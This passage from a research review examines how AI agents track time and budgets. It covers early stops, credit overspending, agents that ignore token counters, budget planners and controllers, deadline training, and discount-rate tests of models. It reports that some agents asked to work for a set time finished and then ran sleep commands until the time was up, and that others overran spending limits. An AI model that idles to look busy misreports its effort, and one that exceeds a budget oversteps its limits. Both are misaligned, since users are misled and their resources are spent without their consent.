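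Fable also miscounted time because it tended to think first and start counting only when it first looked at a clock. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. This tracking failure explains some of the overruns, but the early exits look more like completion stops.

Astra and Sol ran in Codex and Fable ran in Claude Code, so the harness might have explained the gap. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks. Fable was on time in 5% of runs in Claude Code and 1% in Codex. Astra fell from 61% in Codex to 27% in Claude Code, but its running time still varied with the requested time far more than Fable's did in either harness. The model therefore explains most of the gap. Part of Astra's drop may come from the service that supplied the model for the swapped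 runs, because Astra also missed the requested time more often when the researchers changed only the service.

Agents sometimes met the request without working the whole time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that needed tools. In 11, the agent was still improving its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. Sol did this in 3 of 13 such runs. The agents that slept tracked the time well enough to fill it exactly but apparently judged that nothing was left to do, so they would probably have stopped early if nobody had asked them to stay.

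Asking for more time also raised scores on only 23% to 25% of tasks between the shortest and longest requests. Scores stayed the same on nearly two thirds and must have fallen on most of the rest, so some of the rises are probably ordinary variation between runs. Many of the tasks were closed questions or had pass-or-fail grades, where an agent that has the right answer gains nothing by continuing and it is sensible to stop early. In other cases, stopping early lowered the score. Fable scored 36% on one computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes, and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

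AutoLab and FrontierSWE show larger benefits from further work because they award partial credit for continued improvement. An agent that stops two hours into a ten-hour optimisation task is therefore more likely to miss out on a better score than one that answers a science question in 20 seconds. Each AgentTime agent ran each task only once per requested length, and all the requests used the same wording, so the single-task figures are rough.

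Astra's results are also evidence against a fixed preference for finishing soon, because adding one sentence made its running time closely match the request. Without such a sentence, an agent has to infer how much effort the user wants, and it may infer that the user wants an adequate answer quickly.

### Whether "impatience" is the right word

*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research, lists a related behaviour, "impatience and premature convergence", among agents' common failures. Agents find one approach that runs and then keep patching it when they could have tried alternatives. The paper lists poor time management separately, which includes starting compute-heavy jobs before checking the code and leaving no time for final comparisons.

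Patching one approach could reflect a low discount factor, since a patch may raise the score at once, while a new approach takes effort now and may raise it only hours later. But the agent in this description is still working, and other explanations fit equally well. It may not have thought of an alternative, overrated the approach it had, or believed that a new one would take too long. The description in *ResearchGym* does not show which explanation is right, so "premature convergence" is the better-supported half of the label.

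*InnovatorBench* (2025), another test of research agents, describes a more telling case, in which an agent had started a training job that would take about ten hours and knew it had roughly 21 hours left. It stopped the job to look for a faster method and ended up with a worse result. *InnovatorBench* calls this impatience and shortsighted decision-making. Miscounting the remaining time is unlikely to be the cause, since the agent knew the figure and had enough time to run the job twice.

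Even so, stopping the job did not commit the agent to an early, smaller reward. It could have searched for a faster method for up to 11 hours and still had time to run the original job from the start. A patient agent that was too confident of finding a faster method might have taken the same risk. The case for impatience would be stronger if the agent also abandoned long jobs when it had no prospect of finding a faster method.

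## Spending past the limit, and what budget counters and planners change

Other agents fail in the opposite way and use up their budget before the work is done. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which an agent had 50 credits for paid data tools, each with its price in its description. The user wanted Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent began with a cash-flow tool that cost 38 credits. It correctly noted that 12 were left, said it would spend them on the balance sheet, and then called a tool that cost 23. The run ended 11 credits over budget, and the answer lacked the revenue and current ratio the user had asked for. A different cash-flow tool cost 9 credits, which would have left enough for the balance sheet and an 11-credit income statement.

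To stay within a budget, an agent has to know what is left, plan its remaining purchases around that amount, and stop before any action that would exceed it. When this agent made the 38-credit purchase, it knew what was left but failed at the other two. The researchers call this kind of early overspending myopic, but impatience does not explain the purchase, because the user gets nothing until the final answer, and starting with the expensive tool did not bring that answer any closer.

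### How often agents break a budget they can see

Liu, Tian and colleagues gave agents 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a test of multi-step tool use. They offered 20 relevant tools for each task, assigned each tool a random price between 5 and 50 credits, and set the budget at 50. A run that went over budget counted as a failure, however good its answer.

| Model | What the agent had | Runs within budget | Tasks solved | Average spend |
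|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 102.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Prices and running spend | 67.2% | 30.9% | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | INTENT, a planner | 100% | 63.8% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | No cost information | 24.7% | 18.1% | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | Prices and running spend | 87.6% | 48.5% | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | INTENT, a planner | 100% | 76.0% | 29.2 |

Cost information cut GPT-4.1 mini's average spending by more than half. Much of the original overspending therefore came from not knowing the prices or the limit. But even with this information, the model broke the budget in 32.8% of tasks, which the researchers attribute mainly to repeated retries and fruitless exploration. GPT-5 nano, which reasons before it acts, broke the budget in 12.4%. Both are small models, and larger ones might do better.

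### A planner that prices the rest of the plan

INTENT is a planner that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a paid call, INTENT holds the call and simulates the rest of the run. The agent chooses each later action as usual, while a small language model generates the tools' replies, assuming that every call returns the result it was meant to get. This shows the agent's current plan without spending any of the budget.

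Real calls often fail, and agents tend to retry them. A separate model therefore estimates the probability ρ that each call will give the agent what it wants. If the agent keeps retrying a call with price *c* until it works, it will need 1/ρ attempts on average, at an expected cost of c/ρ. The planner allows the proposed call if the agent can afford it now and if

w × (c₁/ρ₁ + c₂/ρ₂ + …) ≤ B

where *B* is the remaining budget and *w* is a caution setting, which the researchers fixed at 0.5. Otherwise it blocks the call and shows the agent the predicted sequence of tools, with their prices and chances of success, so that it can revise the plan.

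With INTENT, the agent again proposed the 38-credit tool first on the Google task. The planner gave that call a 35% chance of success, for an expected cost of about 109 credits, and predicted that an 11-credit income statement would follow. Half of the 120-credit total is about 60, which exceeds 50, so the planner blocked the call. The agent then tried a 7-credit tool with a 2% chance of success, and the planner blocked that too. The planner allowed the 9-credit tool, and the three reports together came to 43 credits.

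The simulation contributed less to the results than this example suggests. GPT-4.1 mini still solved 60.2% of tasks when the planner evaluated only the proposed call, without simulating later steps, so most of the improvement over 30.9% must come from the rest of the system. Blocking helps directly, because a run that would have failed for overspending can still produce an answer. The planner's success estimates also come from a model trained on tens of thousands of past tool calls, information the agent lacks. An agent without those records may plan sensibly and still spend its credits on a tool that rarely works.

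### What the Budget Tracker adds at each step

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler addition, called Budget Tracker, on web-search agents. After every tool response, it inserts a short block of text listing how many search queries and web pages the agent has used and how many of each remain. The agent also receives spending guidance at the start.

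| Budget remaining | Searches | Pages to open | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries at once | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 | Close the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 minimal search or page, only if essential | Same allowance | Avoid the depleted tool |

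The researchers tested the tracker on three question sets: BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching; BrowseComp-ZH, its Chinese counterpart; and HLE-Search, expert questions that require a search. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the tracker.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
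|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6, 14.6 | 31.5, 32.9 | 20.5, 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7, 10.7 | 26.5, 28.7 | 14.7, 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2, 14.0 | 29.1, 31.1 | 20.5, 23.0 |

All nine comparisons show a gain, though the gains are small and some are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Better rationing cannot explain them, because agents rarely ran out of budget without the tracker. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches and 1.4 pages per BrowseComp question and never reached either limit, and Flash exhausted its searches on only 2.6% of questions. Agents tended to stop because they thought they had a good enough answer or were stuck, as in the completion stops described earlier. The tracker seems to help here partly by reminding agents that they can search more.

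Rationing could matter more with a limit of 10 searches and 10 pages. At that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of BrowseComp questions without the tracker and 12.8% with it. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that the agent with the tracker did slightly better than the plain agent did with ten times the budget (12.6%), and cost about 31% less. But at the same limit, the tracker raised the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents, because the agent searched a little more and opened nearly twice as many pages.

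### Digging deeper or changing course

BATS, a larger system by the same researchers, adds planning and checking to the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones that can produce candidate answers and narrow ones that can confirm or reject them. It then keeps a branching checklist, marks each step as pending, done, failed or partial, and records what each step used. Failed steps stay on the list so the agent does not repeat them.

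When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model check it against every condition in the question and mark each condition as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. The model then makes one of three decisions:

- If every condition is satisfied, it accepts the answer.
- If a few conditions remain unverifiable, the approach is sound and enough budget remains to correct it, the agent continues on the same path.
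- If the approach has reached a dead end, searches have failed repeatedly or too little budget remains for another useful attempt on this path, the agent changes course.

Before continuing or changing course, the model writes a summary of what it found and why the attempt failed. Even after accepting an answer, the agent starts new attempts until one of its budgets runs out. A final prompt is then used to pick the best accepted answer.

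With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions, nearly double the plain agent's 12.6%. Comparing the published variants attributes 2.0 points of the gain to the tracker and 4.1 to planning and checking. The remaining 5.9 points, nearly half the gain, came from making the agent keep trying after an answer had been accepted, much like the simulated restarts in Zheng and colleagues' study. BATS used 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, compared with about 10 cents for the plain agent.

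BATS was still more cost-effective than simple repetition. On BrowseComp-ZH, a version that stopped at the first accepted answer scored about 37% at roughly 23 cents per question. Running the plain agent many times and taking the most common answer cost more than 50 cents per question for a similar score.

Liu, Tian and colleagues also ran BATS on their priced tools. With GPT-4.1 mini, BATS solved 53.0% of tasks, compared with INTENT's 63.8%. With GPT-5 nano, it solved 52.8%, slightly more than the 48.5% the model solved with cost information alone. INTENT had an advantage in this comparison because BATS had no records of which tools usually worked, and the researchers had to adapt it from separate budgets for each tool to a single shared budget.

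### Coding agents that ignored the counter

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, published in 2026, reports almost the opposite result. Its main agent used GPT-5.4 to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line. Each task had a budget of 50,000 tokens. The prompt included a counter of tokens used and remaining, and a warning that if the agent exceeded the budget, the run would stop, its work would not count, and the task would fail.

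Agents from several model families never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages. Ramp found no meaningful change in success, spending or the number of turns, though it published no figures for these. Telling the agents that their score would fall as they used more tokens changed nothing either.

Ramp then gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, and the agent never used it in more than 5,000 turns. These agents did not spend less to avoid the limit, either. A request could have saved a run that was about to hit the limit, and the setup did not penalize asking. The agents seem to have ignored the budget, although Ramp does not report how many of those turns came close to the limit.

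In another test, the harness paused at the limit and made the agent choose between more budget and ending the run. Agents chose more budget 97% of the time when the wording made it the default, and 79% of the time when the wording gave both options equal status. Even 79% is weak evidence that the agents were wasteful, because turning down the budget meant abandoning a task they had been told to finish, and they gained nothing from saving tokens.

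As a remedy, Ramp proposes giving the decision to a separate model, which it calls a controller. The controller receives the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed, but not the coding agent's assessment of its own progress. Approving earns the controller 1 point if the task later succeeds and 0 if it fails, while denying always earns half a point, so it should approve only when the chance of success is above 50%.

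Ramp tested six models as controllers on 100 paused runs, half of which would have succeeded with more budget. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 67%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 (65%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (67%) clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing. Ramp describes most of the controllers as approving more budget in almost every case, but its accuracy figures imply approval rates of only 53% to 59%. The controllers mainly struggled to tell promising runs from hopeless ones, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that models recognise failure late.

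When Ramp supplied the probability of success for each task, all six controllers decided correctly every time. They could compare the probability with one half but could not estimate it. They were also easily swayed by advice from an imaginary colleague. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 100% when the advice was correct and from 6% to 52% when it was wrong.

Ramp sells spend-management products, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need spending controls outside the agent. Its experiments support the claim that its agents controlled their own spending badly. They offer less support for using a separate controller, because four of the six controllers did barely better than chance without outside information.

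### Why the two teams disagree

The type of task does not explain the conflict, because Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the Budget Tracker on SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, the same benchmark and harness that Ramp used. With a limit of 50 tool calls, their Gemini 3 Flash Preview agent solved 36.8% of the tasks without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using about 46 calls either way.

The budget in that experiment was tight: the plain agent's success rate rose to 53.2% with 60 calls and 63.0% with 70, so many runs probably reached the limit of 50 with work unfinished. Pacing can help more when the limit is tight, which may explain why the gain was far larger than in web search. But tightness cannot explain Ramp's result by itself, because Ramp drew its 100 paused runs from tasks that had hit the 50,000-token limit, so its budget also ran out at least some of the time, and the web-search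 agents gained a little even when their limit never constrained them.

Added guidance is a more plausible explanation. The Budget Tracker tells an agent what to do at each level of remaining budget, whereas Ramp's counter gave a number and a warning. In the bargaining experiments, a vague instruction to hurry also worked better than an exact countdown. But guidance may not be essential, because GPT-4.1 mini spent much less in Liu, Tian and colleagues' test when given only prices and a running total. No published test of the tracker separates its numbers from its advice. In the coding comparison, stating the cap once might also have produced some of the gain, if the plain agent did not know it had one.

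A budget counted in tool calls may also be easier to plan with than one counted in tokens, even if both counters are accurate. An agent with five calls left can combine several commands into one call or submit what it has, but an agent with 5,000 tokens left usually doesn't know how many its next action will use, since that depends on how long it reasons and how much the tool returns.

The models also differed. Ramp's main agent used GPT-5.4, and Ramp suggests that training gives models no reason to save tokens. But some models do react to token counts, such as the Claude models that wrapped up early with plenty of room left. A decisive test would give both models the same tasks with call and token budgets, each with and without guidance. Until then, differences in guidance, budget unit and model remain the most likely explanations for the different results, and the evidence isn't enough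 to rank them.

### Training models to keep to a limit

Early work on budgets studied models that reason without tools, where the main thing to limit is the length of the text. The s1 method (2025) controlled length from outside the model, for example by adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to reward a model for both answering correctly and keeping to a length stated in the prompt, and found that this worked better than s1. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach in a larger model. Each instruction included a maximum of between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. The model trained for about 300 steps to match the stated length, then for about 100 steps to use fewer tokens where it could.

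Because tool calls break the link between length and time, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a model to work to clock time instead. They gave it a tool that reports elapsed time and rewarded it as follows:

- A late answer earned nothing.
- A wrong answer that arrived on time in the right format earned a small fixed reward.
- A correct answer on time earned that reward, a reward for accuracy, and a bonus proportional to sin(π/2 × t/T), where *t* is the time used and *T* the limit.

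The bonus rewards the model for using more of its time, but it flattens near the deadline. Using half of the time earns 71% of the maximum bonus and using 90% earns 99%, so the model gains little from using the last 10%. During training, the researchers also scaled the reported writing time up or down to imitate slower and faster machines, so a model that judged time only by how much it had written would misjudge how much had passed.

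In a test of the result, each model had 75% of the time it had taken on the same question without a limit. The table shows the share of answers that arrived on time for two sets of math problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of science questions (GPQA).

| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After training on timed examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
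| Timed examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Timed examples, then time-based reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the timed examples, which the researchers generated with a larger model that had a timer. Time-based reinforcement learning added at most seven points. On AIME, that is two more answers on time if the set had 30 problems, as the percentages suggest. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded accuracy regardless of time, undid much of what the model had learned. This may help explain why capable models still ignore clocks.

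The final model checked the timer on every question in this test, and its reasoning grew longer when it had more time, whereas the original model's reasoning hardly changed in length. The final model still missed nearly half of these deadlines. Ma and colleagues also report much higher scores on four text adventure games, but all four were in the training set, so those scores are little evidence of how well the skill transfers. The time bonus could also teach the model to idle until the deadline, as some of the AgentTime agents did, because it rewards using time even when the model has nothing left to do.

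### Supplying the probabilities

A model may have accurate information about what each action uses up and still choose badly because it lacks good estimates of how likely each action is to succeed. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The player can guess immediately or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the final prize by γ. The rules set γ regardless of the player's patience, so even a fully patient player should guess early, and therefore look hasty, when γ is low.

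The researchers compared the model's moves with a simple rule: guess if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise check that box. Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. At γ = 0.5, the player should guess, for an expected prize of 0.6. At γ = 0.9, it should check until it knows where the prize is, which is worth about 0.86.

Qwen3-8B followed the rule in 23% of games without the probabilities and in 94% with them. When it had the probabilities but could not reason before answering, it followed the rule in only 20%, so it needed both the probabilities and the reasoning. The 23% should not count as poor planning, because nobody can apply this rule without the probabilities. The rule is also slightly wrong for three boxes. For example, when the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% and γ = 0.55, it calls for a check worth about 0.43 even though a guess is worth 0.5.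 The average prize, which does not depend on the rule being right, rose from 0.476 to 0.625 with the probabilities.

In practical tasks, someone has to estimate the probabilities, and the gains were smaller. In a question-answering test, the model could answer from memory or look something up at a penalty. Its stated confidence was badly wrong until the researchers corrected it using other questions with known answers. Giving the model the corrected probability raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

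In another task, the model had to read data files whose format it could partly guess from the file name. It could run its code straight away or test features of the format first, with a penalty for each test. A version trained by reinforcement learning always tested first, even when the penalty for testing was high and the penalty for running code was low. With estimated probabilities for each format, it adapted to the penalties, and its reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. A habit of testing or guessing could look like patience or impatience, but in this experiment better estimates changed the model's choice.

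### What Anthropic now builds in

Some products now include budget controls too. Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation from 2025 describes a cap on the tokens a model can use for reasoning before it answers, and notes that the model might not use all of a large allowance. The cap applies only to reasoning, not to a whole agent run.

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 now receive the automatic context-window updates described earlier, and Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. Developers who want a countdown on newer models have to turn on task budgets. These are in beta for most models since Claude Opus 4.7, including Fable 5.2, but are unavailable in Claude Code.

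The minimum task budget is 20,000 tokens. The budget counts each piece of text once, even though the developer's software resends the whole conversation with every request. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens makes three requests. It generates 5,000 tokens in the first, reads a 2,800-token tool result and generates 4,000 tokens in the second, and reads 1,200 and generates 6,000 in the third. This uses 19,000 tokens and leaves 81,000. The model also reasons less as the budget runs down.

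After a long first task, the model may still see a lower countdown than the developer intended. A new message from the user starts a fresh budget, but earlier parts of the conversation that remain in the context currently count against it. Anthropic advises developers to measure what their tasks normally use before they set a budget. It does not publish how closely the models keep to one, so the existence of the countdown does not show how well agents plan with it.

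### What would have saved the Google run

The methods fix different parts of the problem, and a budget counter fixes the least. It shows the agent how much of its budget is left, but the agent in the Google run already had that information.

| Method | Part it mainly repairs | What the agent still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token or call counter | Knowing the budget | A plan, and the habit of using the number |
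| Budget Tracker | Knowing, with simple rules for planning | Willingness to follow the rules |
| BATS | Planning, and the decision to continue | Sound judgement of its own answers |
| INTENT | Planning and heeding | A workable alternative when the planner blocks a call |
| Separate controller | Heeding | A controller that can tell which runs will succeed |
| Timely Machine's training | Knowing and heeding | A clock, and enough skill to finish sooner |
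| Calibrate-Then-Act | Planning | Good probability estimates from elsewhere |

The Budget Tracker's rules would not have prevented the 38-credit purchase, since under them an agent with its whole budget left is supposed to explore freely. A hard block would have stopped the 23-credit call, but by then the agent could no longer afford the balance sheet at that price. Buying all three reports required adding up the likely cost of the whole plan before the first purchase, and the agent had enough information about prices to do that itself.

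## Time preferences measured when the time is stated

When a question states every delay, the model doesn't have to count steps or check a clock. If it still prefers the earlier reward, a tracking failure is unlikely to be the cause, so these questions are the fairest test of real impatience.

### Fitting a discount rate to money questions

The usual question offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Researchers vary the later sum to find the point at which the model becomes willing to wait. With a steady annual interest rate *r* and a delay of *T* years, a chooser is indifferent between $100 now and

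X = 100 × e^(rT)

A model that switches at $105 for a one-year delay therefore has an implied rate of about 4.9%.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of them. For each delay, they plotted how often the model waited at each sum. Ideally, a model with a given interest rate would switch from never waiting to always waiting at a single sum. They found the interest rate for which this pattern was closest to the model's curve. A reliability score measures the fit, with 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for random answers.

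| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% |

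These six include the lowest and highest overall rates of the 16. Every model except the old Gemini 1.5 Pro had a reliability score of at least 0.80.

A high implied rate could also come from bad arithmetic, so Fish and colleagues ran a separate competence test. They added a line to the prompt stating the interest rate the user wanted the model to apply, from 1% to 20%, and tested only the amounts closest to the correct switching point. The 15 models they tested chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 100%, so bad arithmetic does not explain its high implied rate.

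None of these rates could explain why an agent quits a ten-hour run after two hours. At 5% a year, a result eight hours away loses about 0.005% of its value, and at 24.8% it loses about 0.02%.

But the rates may not measure time preference. A person who can earn 5% on savings should turn down a later payment that returns less, however patient they are. A model choosing for a user may simply be applying what it knows about interest rates.

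Gemini 3 Pro Preview's reasons suggest other causes too. In one of 20 trials, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month, writing that the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and keeping track of it would be a burden. The same concerns can make a patient person look impatient. They matter more over short delays, when there is little interest to offset them, which may be why the one-month rate is so high.

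### The same model can look patient and impatient

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard 27-item questionnaire on delayed money. The answers are used to estimate *k*, the daily discount rate in the hyperbolic curve 1 / (1 + kt) described earlier. Under default prompts, Qwen3-4B had a *k* of 0.0025, while Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model each had 0.0016. The human controls in an earlier study had 0.013. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today, compared with $93 to $95 at the models' rates.

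A closer test made the Qwen models look much less patient. For each item, the researchers searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B's median *k* rose to 0.018, above the human figure, and its mean rose to 0.076. When it reasoned before answering, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 items, and once it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Sometimes its reasoning favoured one option but it answered with the other.

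The low questionnaire figures may therefore reflect familiarity with a well-known test, or with the range of sums it uses, rather than a stable preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found little stability in choices about sums of roughly $25 to $85. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the premium for waiting is larger and less often when the delay is longer, but most of the models tested did not show this pattern.

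These results show that one coherent set of answers is not enough to establish a general time preference. They do not necessarily contradict the high reliability scores in *EconEvals*, which mostly reflect whether a model responds sensibly to larger sums at a fixed delay. *EconEvals* also used different models and prompts.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could use a stated deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, so choosing it was correct, not a sign of impatience. Several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, chose it 95% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, chose it about half the time because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed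 first.

The researchers attribute the Claude models' success to a crude rule because the models switched abruptly to the larger sum once the deadline reached ten years. The abrupt switch is weak evidence, since a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence of a crude rule, because their answers began to depend on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years.

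With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time, and the order of the options made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices depended heavily on the order. It chose the ten-year option every time that option was listed second but only 23% of the time when it was listed first, so its overall rate of 62% is not good evidence of a mild preference for waiting.

### Time preference inside a model

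If a model has a time preference, we might be able to read it directly from the model's internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by training probes, simple classifiers that take internal activity as input, to distinguish short-term from long-term options. The best probe was right 99.2% of the time.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore copied activity between runs whose prompts gave different time horizons, to see which parts of the network changed the choice. Several methods pointed to the upper half of the network, especially one of the layers that move information between words. Activity there formed clusters ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. Just before the model replied, this ordering had mostly been replaced by a split between the short-term and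 long-term options.

That split makes it hard to tell why an agent makes a choice. An agent that thinks a deadline is near and an agent that dislikes waiting would both be about to choose the short-term option, so a probe at that point might give the same result for both. A probe at an earlier point might separate them, but the researchers did not test this. They also found that the same region carries information about accumulated errors in a chain of reasoning, so it is not specific to time.

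They then steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activity as it ran. At the most effective setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold. Steering in the opposite direction made open-ended answers focus more on urgent problems. Stronger steering damaged the text.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to financial advice. It derives the pattern from short-term and long-term answers, then tests it on users' questions about whether to take one sum now or another later. It reports that the effect generalises to these questions, which it did not use to derive the pattern.

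Researchers can shift these answers by steering the model internally, but the results don't show whether steering changes how much the model values later outcomes, how far ahead it expects to plan, or only its style of advice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tests on agents in long tasks to future work.

### Asking for patience in the prompt

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tried to shift the time preferences of 12 models with a plain instruction to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model saw eight questions offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model had to reply with the number of the first question where it would wait for the later payment.

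Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the right direction. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Across repeated trials, some models gave the same answer every time, while others gave varying answers.

The reply format may explain part of this. A more patient chooser switches earlier and so gives a lower number, and a model could easily get that backwards. The questions are also too coarse to detect ordinary patience. Waiting three weeks to turn 19 cents into 20 is worthwhile at any annual rate below about 89%, so every model in the *EconEvals* table should switch at the second question if it applies its implied rate. An instruction to be future-oriented can then hardly change the answer, and the test mainly measures whether a model follows an instruction to be impatient.

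DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also responded to assigned roles, favouring later payments as a finance minister and earlier ones in a disaster. The researchers conclude that these models can adapt their time orientation, but a model that was good at playing characters would give the same answers.

### The marshmallow experiment

In the Stanford marshmallow experiments, a young child sat alone with a treat and could eat it at once or wait for a larger reward. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted this for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each of about 20 steps, the harness gave the agent the elapsed time in minutes, and the agent answered "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the agent's run, while waiting to the end earned 2.

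Across 19,200 runs, 24.1% of agents ate early. The agents did not have to keep count. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with the same structure and notes that agents also face no uncertainty about whether the reward will arrive. Eating early therefore looks like good evidence of impatience.

The timing fits a fixed time preference only partly. With 20 minutes to go, an agent should eat if its discount factor is below about 0.966 per minute, because 2 × 0.966^20 is about 1. If it decides to wait, then a minute later it has even more reason to wait, because the larger reward is closer. This is also true of hyperbolic discounting. An agent with a fixed time preference should therefore eat at the first opportunity or not at all.

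Steep discounting could explain the roughly 12.5% of agents that ate at their first decision, but not the 11.6% that waited at first and ate later. Random variation could explain the later eaters, since an average chance of about 0.75% per minute of choosing to eat instead of wait would produce that many.

The prompts explain much more. The researchers gave most agents an age, a level of craving for sweets, or both. The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child, and 7.5 times higher for one playing a senior, than for one playing an adult. They were about 33 times higher for an agent told it craved sweets than for one told it felt neutral about them. When the prompt mentioned neither age nor craving, nearly all agents waited to the end.

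The 24.1% is therefore an average over characters that the researchers chose, and a different mix would have produced a different figure from the same model. Four age settings, four craving settings, two social settings and two rules for self-questioning make 64 combinations, which matches the number in the experiment. If the runs were spread evenly, only one in 16 had neither an age nor a craving.

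Obedience could explain the effect of craving, because telling an agent that it craves sweets comes close to telling it to eat them. It explains the effect of age less well, because telling an agent that it is 75 doesn't instruct it to eat a marshmallow. Role-play, in which the model acts as it expects a 75-year-old to act, explains that effect better.

Role-play can also make a model more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user. In the human study, heroin users discounted more steeply than controls. When the model reasoned first, it chose the later payment on 22 of 27 items and wrote about recovery and self-control. It also agreed to wait 117 days for a payment that was no larger. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) uses role-play to generate synthetic human data, prompting a language model to imitate children in the marshmallow test.

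Two other changes had smaller effects. Agents ate slightly more often when they could see what others did, and 75.4% waited to the end, compared with 76.3% of isolated agents. Requiring agents to ask themselves questions before each decision raised the share that ate from 22.3% to 25.8%. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions may have drawn attention to the temptation, and such attention also shortened waiting in the Stanford studies.

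The agents without an assigned character come closest here to testing the model's own preference, and they waited. But the model may have recognised a famous test in which waiting is considered the better choice. Waiting is also weak evidence of patience when the reward doubles. An agent could wait 20 minutes for a doubled reward even if it discounted outcomes by nearly half every 20 minutes. At that rate, a gain one hour away keeps about an eighth of its value, so the same agent could still be far too impatient for a ten-hour run. Waiting for a smaller final reward, such as 1.05 points, would have put a much tighter limit on how impatient the agents could be.

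### When patient answers meet early exits

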